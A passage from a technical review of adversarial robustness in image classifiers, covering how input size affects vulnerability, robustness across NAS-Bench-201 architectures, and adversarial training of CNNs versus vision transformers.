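The effect of input size is the most surprising of these results, since a sharper picture ought to make classification easier. A possible explanation starts with a single linear score $o = \sum_i w_i x_i$ computed from $d$ pixel values. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ does best with an FGSM step, in which the gradient is simply the list of weights. The score then shifts by

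$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \;\leq\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2$$

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same magnitude, so if the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights stays fixed as the image grows, the damage can grow with the square root of $d$.

It is reasonable to expect a fixed $\ell_2$ norm, at least before training, because engineers initialize weights randomly with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, $d$. This keeps signal strength steady from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the $\ell_2$ norm is about 1 for any $d$. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used this example to correct an earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they overlooked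 that weights shrink as $d$ grows.

The norm that limits the attack makes a large difference. With every weight at $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ and a fixed budget, enlarging the picture from 224 to 320 pixels per side has these effects:

| Budget | Largest shift in the score | With weights of $1/\sqrt{d}$ | From 224 to 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ | 43% larger |
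| $\ell_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon$ | unchanged |
| $\ell_1$ | $\varepsilon\max_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ | 30% smaller |

The damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Since $d$ grows with the square of the image's side, the damage grows in proportion to the side. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ rows depend on keeping the budget fixed as the image grows. RobustART's smallest $\ell_2$ budget, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by 0.33 brightness levels at 224 pixels per side but by 0.23 at 320. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead increase the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets to keep the change per pixel constant, vulnerability rises with $\sqrt{d}$ under every norm.

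Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs at the start of training in fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations (which set negative responses to zero), almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover networks with shortcuts, such as ResNets, but the researchers expect the principle to extend to these networks. They also found that average pooling weakens the effect, so vulnerability may grow more slowly than $\sqrt{d}$ in ResNets, which end with average pooling.

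Training could remove the effect altogether. Suppose someone enlarges an image by replacing each pixel with a $k \times k$ block of copies. A linear classifier could divide each weight by $k^2$ and apply the result to every copy. Its score and the $\ell_1$ norm of its weights would stay the same, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker would gain nothing from the larger image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, then trained CNNs with equal numbers of weights on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, and the networks became easier to attack. Ordinary training had evidently not reached a more robust solution. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed the dependence on size but somewhat reduced accuracy. The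 dependence was much the same for ImageNet photographs grouped into 12 classes and shrunk from 256 pixels per side.

Tang and colleagues found that from EfficientNet-B0 to B4, robustness to PGD falls under an $\ell_\infty$ budget but rises under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets. The linear model predicts a contrast between norms because the input grows, from 224 pixels for B0 to 240 for B1 and 260 for B2. In that model, going from B0 to B2 would have the same effect as strengthening an $\ell_\infty$ attack by 16%, while robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks should stay flat. The observed rise in $\ell_2$ robustness suggests that something else about the larger EfficientNets helps.

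That other factor is hard to identify, because the larger EfficientNets are also deeper and wider. They may also need a different learning rate or a longer schedule than the aligned recipe gives them. The pattern doesn't always hold, since B3 was more robust than B0 to attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ limit under the A3 recipe in Hesse and colleagues' tests.

The supernets give better evidence about the effect of input size than EfficientNet, because the same filters process every size and the other factors are meant to stay fixed. But a 3 × 3 filter covers a smaller part of the scene when the image is larger. Some of the loss in robustness could therefore come from this smaller coverage, rather than from the extra pixels the attacker can change. That would agree with the finding that larger filters help. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the input at 320 pixels but let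 the attacker change only a 224-pixel version before it is enlarged. If robustness returned to its level at 224 pixels, the extra pixels would be the cause.

### All 6,466 networks in one search space

Random samples can miss the best designs, but *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) defines a search space small enough to test every network. Each network repeats one cell, a small module with four nodes joined by six connections. Each connection has five options: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut that copies its input, or nothing. That gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, of which 6,466 are truly different.

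Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 networks after ordinary training. They used small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 120-class, 16 × 16-pixel version of ImageNet. Every network had the same training recipe, so differences in robustness come from the cell, apart from chance variation between runs.

The cell's design strongly affected robustness. Among 408 networks with exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions, and therefore equal numbers of weights, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from 21% to 40%. Most of the 20 most robust networks placed one convolution after the other. None of the 20 had a convolution on the direct connection from the cell's input to its output, though a plain shortcut there seemed to do no harm. Jung and colleagues suggest that stacking convolutions improves robustness,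 while a single convolution from the cell's input to its output increases sensitivity.

They also tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR images. The networks' rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a cell that does well on one corruption may do badly on another. An average over corruptions, such as the ImageNet-C score, can hide these differences.

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 networks on adversarial examples with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, again using small images and three random seeds each. They compared their rankings of the networks with those of Jung and colleagues using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table gives the correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255.

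| Ranking after ordinary training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.382 |

Clean accuracy thus predicted later robustness far better than accuracy under PGD did, probably because PGD at 8/255 defeats almost every ordinarily trained network, leaving their scores too similar to rank. RobustART's WCAR has the same problem at medium and large perturbation budgets.

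The correlation of 0.970 is less useful for choosing a network than it looks, because it is raised by the many designs in the search space that do badly on every measure. Wu and colleagues found that the clean and robust rankings agreed well for the weaker networks but less well for the best ones, which a designer would be choosing between.

Results from the two datasets do seem consistent on one feature of the cell. The ten best adversarially trained networks used 3 × 3 convolutions on most connections, but a shortcut worked best on the fourth. If Wu and colleagues numbered the connections as Jung and colleagues did, the fourth is the direct path from input to output, where a convolution appeared harmful after ordinary training.

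### What a search for robustness optimises

An ordinary search looks for the architecture with the highest clean accuracy. A search for robustness replaces that score with a measure of robustness $R$:

$$\max_{a}\; R\big(a, w^*(a)\big) \qquad\text{where}\qquad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L(a,w)$$

Here $a$ is the architecture and $w^*(a)$ are its weights after training with loss $L$. Both lines take a lot of computation, because the first requires attacking each candidate and the second requires training it.

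According to Jung and colleagues, Guo and colleagues were the first to search directly for a robust architecture, in *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2020). They reduced the computation needed for training by evaluating candidates with a supernet's shared weights, and found the RobNet family of networks. Later methods also reduced the computation needed to attack the candidates. Hosseini and colleagues replaced accuracy under attack with either a certified lower bound on robustness or a bound on the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each pixel. Mok and colleagues favoured architectures whose loss has little curvature around each image.

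Jung and colleagues computed two such substitutes, the size of the Jacobian and the largest curvature, for all 6,466 networks. Both predicted the robustness ranking well at small perturbation budgets but not at larger ones, especially under Auto-PGD. This is expected, because a gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Wu and colleagues had more success with a score based on how changes to the weights affect the network's output. The score predicted robustness after adversarial training better when they computed it on attacked images instead of clean ones.

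A search may also exploit a weak attack. Jung and colleagues used local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a design and keeps the improvements, to maximize either clean accuracy or accuracy under FGSM. These are the average results over 100 runs on CIFAR-10, in percent, with attacks limited to 1/255.

| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
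| Search on clean accuracy | 94.7 | 64.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 | 69.6 | 56.9 |
| Search on FGSM accuracy | 93.9 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 23.2 | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| Best value in the space | 94.7 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 73.6 | 58.6 |

The values in the last row may come from different networks. Searching with FGSM almost reached the best possible FGSM accuracy but stayed more than 30 points below the best under Auto-PGD. Some of that gap may not be real, because Jung and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which can overestimate robustness when gradients are masked. Accuracy under Square Attack hardly changed and accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly, although they conclude that the search improved robustness to all the attacks.

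The benefit of searching for robustness nearly disappeared after adversarial training. In Wu and colleagues' version of the experiment, local search on clean accuracy found networks that averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and local search on PGD accuracy raised this to 48.1%. The best network in the space reached 48.2%. At 3/255, searching on clean accuracy gave the better result, 69.2% against 68.9%. These differences are too small to justify attacking every candidate in this search space, although Wu and colleagues present their results as evidence for searching on robust accuracy. All the networks here are small CNNs, so a space that contains transformers might give different results.

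Architecture search can affect robustness even when it doesn't take robustness into account. *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares searched networks with hand-designed ones and argues that complex connections can make a network more robust without adversarial training. Jung and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that searched networks remain vulnerable to a range of attacks. These findings are compatible, because a network may withstand more attacks than others do and still fail against most.

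### Do shared weights predict the robustness of a network trained alone?

Shared weights save a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues needed about 34 hours on 350 GPUs for one dataset and one seed. Compared with CIFAR-10, ImageNet at 224 × 224 has 49 times as many values per image and about 26 times as many training images. If computing time grew in proportion, repeating their work on ImageNet would take a single GPU about 1,700 years, whereas Tang and colleagues used about 20 GPU years for all of RobustART.

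For clean accuracy, the shortcut works well. Yu and colleagues took four subnetworks from their supernet and also trained the same architectures from scratch.

| Subnetwork | Shared weights | Trained alone | Trained with distillation from a larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 76.5% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| M | 78.9% | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| L | 79.5% | 78.2% | 79.2% |
| XL | 80.9% | 79.3% | 80.4% |

The four networks rank in the same order in every column, though this is an easy test because their sizes clearly differ. In the last column, where training uses a form of distillation close to the supernet's own, the accuracy gap nearly disappears. This suggests that most of the shared-weight networks' extra accuracy comes from distillation.

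These results do not show that robustness carries over in the same way. The training recipe can change a network's adversarial robustness a great deal while barely changing its clean accuracy, and supernet training is an unusual recipe. Every network except the largest learns from another network's probabilities. The smallest and largest networks also get more training than those in between, because they are trained at every step. Tang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with batches of 512 pictures, which is about 250,000 steps. With two random subnetworks per step, training would cover at most half a million different ones, out of more than a trillion in a space like that of Yu and colleagues. Nearly all the subnetworks that Tang and colleagues tested would therefore have weights that came entirely from training other networks.

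Uneven training could also distort the effect of size. Tang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, whereas Yu and colleagues kept the learning rate from falling too low so that small networks could catch up. If the small subnetworks in RobustART were still undertrained when training ended, some of the larger ones' advantage may come from learning faster.

The 1,200 networks come from only three training runs, and any peculiarity of a run affects every network taken from it, so sampling more subnetworks would not solve this problem. The findings on lightweight networks and input size are more credible than the others because Tang and colleagues saw similar patterns in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet models that they had trained separately. They had no such separate evidence for the findings on last-stage depth and total filter size. Retraining a few dozen subnetworks independently, with several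 seeds each, would show whether their robustness ranking stays the same.

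## Adversarial training and its dependence on architecture

The RobustART networks discussed so far were trained only on ordinary images, and attacks at the middle budgets make almost all of their correct predictions wrong. Adversarial training attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the altered images. This improves robustness to attacks more than any change of architecture in RobustART, but how it affects performance on clean and corrupted images differs between CNNs and transformers.

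### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training searches for weights $w$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) and Liu and colleagues both treat this as a min-max problem:

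$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(\hat{x}, y; w)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with PGD. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, one training step goes like this:

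1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Move every value by $2\varepsilon/3$, or about 2.7 brightness levels, in the direction that raises the loss, then clip the result to the budget.
3. Repeat until the attack has taken three such steps.
4. Run the altered pictures through the network with their original labels, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.

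Three steps of $2\varepsilon/3$ can move a pixel value by up to $2\varepsilon$, just enough to take it from one end of its permitted range to the other. Every batch needs a new attack because the weights keep changing, and an image that fooled the network earlier in training may not fool it now.

Each attack step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with an attack of $k$ steps multiplies the computation by roughly $k+1$. Researchers therefore use short attacks. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains a ViT-B/16 with two attack steps and tests it with 40, while *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) trains with five. The first paper describes 4/255 as the most common perturbation budget for ImageNet. Tang and colleagues chose twice that budget and a much longer attack.

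| Work | Training budget | Attack steps | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* | 4/255 | 2 | about 3 times |
| Liu and colleagues | 4/255 | 3 | about 4 times |
| *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* | 4/255 | 5 | about 6 times |
| Tang and colleagues, standard scheme | 8/255 | 20 | about 21 times |

### Standard adversarial training in RobustART

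In the standard scheme, the network learns from attacked pictures only. Tang and colleagues applied it to four CNNs, ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 and compared each network with a version that had the same recipe but no attacks. All of them became much more robust to adversarial noise and changed their predictions less often on ImageNet-P. The side effects depended on the family:

| | CNNs | ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 |
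|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Large drop | Small drop |
| ImageNet-C score | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Robustness to system noise | Falls | Rises slightly |

ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8%, a relative drop of almost a quarter, while ViT-B/16's fell from 66.7% to 60.1%, a relative drop of about a tenth. The ResNet was almost ten points more accurate than the ViT before the drop and about two points less accurate after it.

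The ResNet's accuracy loss depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues trained at 4/255, and their ResNet-50 dropped from 75.9% to 66.1%, about half as far as at the other budget. Their ViT-B started at nearly the same accuracy, 75.8%, but dropped only to 73.4%. The transformer therefore has an advantage at both budgets, and a lower starting accuracy doesn't explain it.

The difference between architectures may still depend on the training recipe. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which uses four of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained, reports that the ResNet-101 was trained with SGD on a shorter schedule, while the ViT-B/16, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation. If the ResNet-50 was trained like the ResNet-101, the shorter schedule could explain part of its larger loss.

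### The half scheme

Tang and colleagues also tried a gentler scheme, which they call half adversarial training. Each batch contains every clean picture together with its attacked version, in a ratio of 1:1, so the loss for one picture is in effect

$$L_{\text{half}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[L(x,y;w) + L(x_{\text{adv}},y;w)\Big]$$

Under this scheme, clean accuracy rose for the transformer and the Mixer but still fell for the CNNs. The next table gives the results for ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 under the aligned recipe.

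| Measure | ViT, ordinary | ViT, half scheme | Mixer, ordinary | Mixer, half scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 66.7% | 70.0% | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| WCAR, small budgets | 22.3% | 51.7% | 19.9% | 32.4% |
| WCAR, middle budgets | 0.06% | 22.3% | 0.1% | 13.5% |
| WCAR, large budgets | 0% | 7.6% | 0% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet-C score | 30.0 | 42.3 | 26.6 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 3.9% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
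| ImageNet-O (AUPR) | 18.5% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 19.8% |

Every entry improves, and so do ImageNet-P and system noise. Multiplying WCAR by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that survive:

| Network | Small budgets | Middle budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 14.8% | 0.04% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16, half scheme | 36.2% | 15.6% | 5.3% |
| Mixer-B/16, ordinary | 12.4% | 0.06% | 0% |
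| Mixer-B/16, half scheme | 22.2% | 9.2% | 4.9% |

With adversarial training, the ViT gains 21 points at the small budgets and the Mixer gains 10, although the two began close together. The adversarially trained ViT still misclassifies nearly two-thirds of all test images under these attacks, which in the $\ell_\infty$ case change no pixel by more than half a brightness level.

That is a modest result for a network trained to withstand much larger changes. The ViT-B in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* has nearly the same clean accuracy, 69.1%, and still classifies 34.6% of all images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255. RobustART's ViT scores 15.6% on WCAR at the middle budgets, where the $\ell_\infty$ limit is only 2/255. The tests are not equivalent, because WCAR also includes $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which neither network was trained on. But the half scheme may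 also be responsible. It trains the network on unaltered and heavily altered images, with few in between, and half of the loss comes from the unaltered images, which do not teach the network to resist attacks.

### Which training budget Tang and colleagues used

The training budget in these experiments is unclear. The caption to the half-scheme results above gives 16/255, but the appendix to the same paper lists 8/255 for adversarial training, with 20 steps of 0.002. A later experiment, with the recipe tuned for transformers, used 0.5/255.

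These figures may not conflict, because the appendix describes adversarial training as one of the 11 techniques, which probably means the standard scheme, while the captions describe the half scheme. However, a step of 0.002 is about 0.51/255, so 20 steps can move a pixel value by at most 10.2/255 from the original picture, which is enough to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget but not a 16/255 one. If Tang and colleagues raised the budget without changing the size or number of steps, the half scheme trained on weaker attacks than its caption suggests. With a budget of 0.5/255, a single step of this size would use up the whole budget, so they presumably changed the step size there.

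The standard and half schemes probably differ in budget as well as in their mix of images. ViT-B/16 has a clean accuracy of 60.1% under the standard scheme and 70.0% under the half scheme, but the whole 9.9-point difference can't be attributed to mixing in clean images without comparing the schemes at the same budget.

### Is adversarial training "universally effective" for transformers?

Tang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is "universally effective" for transformers and MLP-Mixers, meaning that it helps against adversarial, natural and system noise. Their aligned recipe leaves ViT-B/16 far below what the architecture can reach, so the result is worth checking with a better recipe. They repeated the experiment with the tuned recipe, using the half scheme at 0.5/255.

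| Measure | Tuned recipe, ordinary | Tuned recipe, half scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| WCAR, small budgets | 18.7% | 75.8% |
| WCAR, middle budgets | 0.04% | 17.9% |
| WCAR, large budgets | 0% | 0.002% |
| ImageNet-C score | 41.5 | 48.5 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| ImageNet-O (AUPR) | 20.9% | 19.5% |

Adversarial training raises the share of all images classified correctly under small-budget attacks from 14.0% to 56.6%, far more than any other change in RobustART. The score on corrupted images rises by seven points, too much to be chance, while clean accuracy falls by less than half a point, which could be chance. Under large-budget attacks, however, only 0.002% of the images classified correctly before the attack remain correct, or roughly one in 50,000. The protection extends somewhat beyond the budget used in training, then disappears. The ImageNet-O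 score falls, though it was already close to chance, and the gain on ImageNet-A is about eight images out of 7,500.

"Universally" is too strong even for RobustART's own results. Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of model sizes and designs, all with standard adversarial training at 4/255. Their ImageNet-C scores are one minus the mCE, properly normalized by AlexNet's errors, and are therefore lower than RobustART's. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary training, followed by an arrow and the figure for adversarial training.

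| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 23.3 → 15.3 | 0.1 → 2.6 | 35.4 → 40.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 51.3 → 56.8 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 → 70.2 | 32.0 → 27.8 | 8.8 → 6.1 | 30.4 → 46.0 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 32.8 → 50.7 |

Only ViT-B reproduces RobustART's finding that adversarial training improves transformers' accuracy on corrupted images. The smaller ViT-S gets worse, as the CNN does. Both transformers lose accuracy on ImageNet-A. The ResNet gains slightly there, probably because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and adversarial training changes which mistakes the network makes. Two other adversarially trained ResNet-50s, from outside sources, score 14.9 and 15.0 on ImageNet-C, so the CNN's decline on corrupted images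 is not specific to one training run.

Some of the decline on ImageNet-C comes from the loss of clean accuracy. The estimate used earlier to interpret RobustART's scores, an average AlexNet error of about 77% on the corrupted images, allows a rough conversion back to plain accuracy. By this conversion, ResNet-50 keeps 54% of its clean accuracy under corruption after ordinary training and 53% after adversarial training, and ViT-S keeps 64% and 63%. Both models become less accurate overall without becoming noticeably more sensitive to corruption. The share falls from 76% to 69% for ConvNeXt-B, which does become more sensitive, and rises from 65% to 70% for ViT-B, which becomes less sensitive.

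On ImageNet-R, by contrast, all four networks improve, and the transformers improve most. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. They filtered fine detail out of test pictures and found that adversarially trained networks needed less detail to classify a picture correctly. Adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine detail, so training on them presumably teaches a network to rely on coarse shapes, which a painting or a toy shares with the real object. However, fog and low contrast also affect coarse structure, so a network that relies on coarse shapes may handle these conditions worse.

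Whether adversarial training also helps a transformer against natural noise depends on the network's size, its starting recipe and the kind of noise. The benefit on corrupted images seems greatest where ordinary training left the most room for improvement. In RobustART, the half scheme adds 12.3 points to the ViT's ImageNet-C score under the weak aligned recipe and 6.9 under the tuned one, though the budgets differ. Dropout, which involves no attacks, raised the same aligned ViT to 40.5, close to the half scheme's 42.3. Much of adversarial training's apparent special benefit to transformers could therefore be ordinary regularisation of an overfitting network.

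### When training fails to converge

ViT-B/16 did not converge when Tang and colleagues trained it with the standard scheme under the tuned recipe. They suspect that heavy augmentation and attacks together make the training images too hard to fit. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* supports this explanation, reporting that the strong augmentation typically used for ViTs hurt adversarial training. Omitting this augmentation, raising the attack budget gradually and using more weight decay gave better results.

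Heavy augmentation does not by itself make adversarial training fail, however. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, and it reached 73.4% clean accuracy. Their perturbation budget was half of RobustART's. Training may fail because a large budget is applied from the first step, when the network can't yet recognise anything.

Liu and colleagues also found that starting from a network already trained on a larger dataset speeds up adversarial training, which probably explains how *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* got useful results from only ten epochs. The paper compares a basic recipe with a modified one in which each training attack randomly ignores the gradient through some attention blocks and leaves some patches unaltered. Accuracies are shares of all images at 4/255, and the last column divides AutoAttack accuracy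 by clean accuracy.

| Network and recipe | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, basic | 62.3% | 33.2% | 32.9% | 28.8% | 46% |
| ViT-B, changed | 69.1% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 50% |
| Swin-B, basic | 73.3% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 37.9% | 52% |
| Swin-B, changed | 74.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 52% |

The changed recipe cuts Swin-B's lead over ViT-B under AutoAttack from nine points to four. About two-thirds of the remaining lead comes from Swin-B's higher clean accuracy, and the rest from Swin-B keeping a slightly larger share of that accuracy under attack. In the table, 80 more steps of PGD lower ViT-B's score by a quarter of a point, while AutoAttack lowers it by another four, so extra PGD steps are a poor substitute for a different attack.

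Swin resists small attacks less well than plain ViTs after ordinary training, but Swin-B outperforms them after adversarial training under both recipes. Liu and colleagues also found Swin the best of the architectures they trained. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that, in small CNNs, clean accuracy predicted the ranking after adversarial training much better than accuracy under a strong attack did. RobustART's ranking of ordinarily trained networks is therefore a poor guide to choosing an architecture for adversarial training.

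### How adversarial examples can raise clean accuracy

In RobustART, training on attacked images surprisingly made ViT and Mixer better at classifying clean ones. One explanation is that attacked images are a form of data augmentation. Each is a new training example with a known label, and it is harder than the original because the attack targets the network's current weaknesses. Such examples help a network that would otherwise memorise its training set.

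What spoils the benefit in a CNN may be batch normalisation. This layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a batch's responses and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}} + \beta$$

Suppose a filter's responses average 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. A batch that mixes the two equally has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, which match neither group. Ignoring the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, batch normalisation then maps a typical clean response of 0 to $(0-1)/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$, whereas statistics from clean images alone would leave it at 0.

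Xie and colleagues proposed AdvProp in 2020, a method that gives the network two sets of normalisation layers. Clean images pass through one set and adversarial images through the other, but both share all other weights. At test time the network uses only the clean set. *EasyRobust* (2025) presents a PyTorch library for training and testing robust networks, which includes this method as switchable batch normalisation. Many other robustness tools supply either attacks or a leaderboard. A common library of training methods makes it easier to train several architectures in the same way.

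Normalisation could also explain the split in RobustART. ViTs and Mixers use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and variance within each image, so attacked images can't disturb the clean ones in the same batch. ResNets use batch normalisation, which computes them across the batch, and the half scheme did not give attacked images a separate set of normalisation layers. Tang and colleagues did not examine this. Training ConvNeXt, a CNN with layer normalisation, with the half scheme would be a simple test. If its clean accuracy rose, normalisation rather than convolution would be the likely reason for the CNNs' drop in clean accuracy.

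Some evidence suggests that a network does not need separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* trained a ViT-B/16 on both kinds of image together, with only a small number of separate weights for each. Separate classification tokens, the extra vectors that a ViT places before its patches, worked as well as separate normalisation layers. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point over a well-trained baseline. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples help only transformers with a poor training recipe, though the gain is far smaller than the 3.3 points in RobustART.

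Pyramid Adversarial Training, a method from 2022 designed for ViTs, changes the attack instead. The usual attack changes each pixel independently within one small budget. The pyramid version adds up perturbations at several scales,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \sum_{s} m_s\, U_s(\delta_s)$$

where $\delta_s$ is a coarse grid of changes, $U_s$ enlarges it to the size of the picture, and $m_s$ sets its strength. A coarse grid can brighten or tint a whole region, so the training pictures vary in ways closer to natural changes in lighting and colour. The aim is better accuracy on clean and unusual pictures rather than protection against an attacker with a fixed budget.

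### Design choices that help under adversarial training

The input layer, though small, matters for robustness. ViT and ConvNeXt both start by cutting the picture into separate patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this patch stem with a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping convolutions that shrinks the picture gradually. They also changed the training scheme. Together, these changes made both architectures more robust to the $\ell_\infty$ attacks used in training, and improved robustness even more against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which were not used in training. With the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt was the most robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and ViT was the most robust to the other two.

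The ranking of the two families thus depends on the attack, even when one team trains both and gives both the better stem. This choice of stem also differs from the advice in research on natural noise. When Wang, Bai and colleagues redesigned ResNets in 2022, 16 × 16 pixel patches lowered the error on corrupted images, while a stack of small convolutions did worse. They used ordinary training, so the two results don't contradict each other, but an engineer who wants both kinds of robustness can't simply adopt both recommendations.

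Activation functions matter because adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to build the attack and once to update the weights. The common ReLU function has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A small change in the picture can push an input across zero, and the gradient then jumps. Smooth alternatives such as SiLU, defined as

$$\text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

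have a slope that changes gradually, so a gradient computed at one point remains informative a little further on. The attack during training becomes stronger and the weight updates more consistent. Bai and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on ImageNet, since a smoother activation function was enough to bring an adversarially trained ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S.

Depth and width are harder to set by rule, because adding either also adds weights. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) recommends keeping the ratio of width to depth within a certain range, together with a convolutional stem, smooth activation functions and a component that rescales whole channels. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a standard WideResNet-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 70.69% at 8/255, and a version redesigned by these rules has 71.07%. Both were trained with 50 million synthetic images. The difference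 is 38 of 10,000 test images, small enough to be chance. The paper reports larger gains on ImageNet, where its starting networks were weaker.

On the same leaderboard, changes to the training recipe have produced much larger gains than changes to the architecture. WideResNet-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 44.0% with the original method of Mądry and colleagues and up to 58.0% with later methods that use neither extra nor synthetic images. For another network on RobustBench, WideResNet-34-R, averaging the weights over the course of training is enough on its own to raise robust accuracy from 61.6% to 62.5%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so the size of these gains may not carry over to ImageNet, but a gain of 0.4 points from architecture is small by comparison.

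### Training at scale and the best results on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues combined a large Swin transformer with augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and pre-training, and reported a robust accuracy above 60% at 4/255. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the published figures for these networks come from a random sample of 1,000 validation images. At 60% accuracy, a sample of that size has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so small differences between the leading networks are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

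*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) went much further by enlarging both the network and the data. Its method, AdvXL, trains a vision transformer with about a billion weights on about a billion images, almost 800 times as many as ImageNet-1K contains. To keep the computation manageable, most of the training uses small images and weak attacks, and a short final stage uses full-sized images and stronger attacks. The network reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, about the same as the accuracy of VGG16, a CNN from 2014, on clean images. Robustness to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks also improved, though training used only $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

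The result shows that a lack of data and computation held earlier networks back. It does not show whether a transformer was necessary, because nobody has trained a CNN on the same billion images with the same attacks.

Other claimed records deserve caution. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, modifies an adversarially trained network by removing small variations of each response around its average. This creates flat regions where gradients vanish, which can cause gradient masking. When RobustBench repeated its tests with an attack that substitutes a usable gradient, the gains disappeared. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 figures below come from RobustBench's separate lists for the two datasets.

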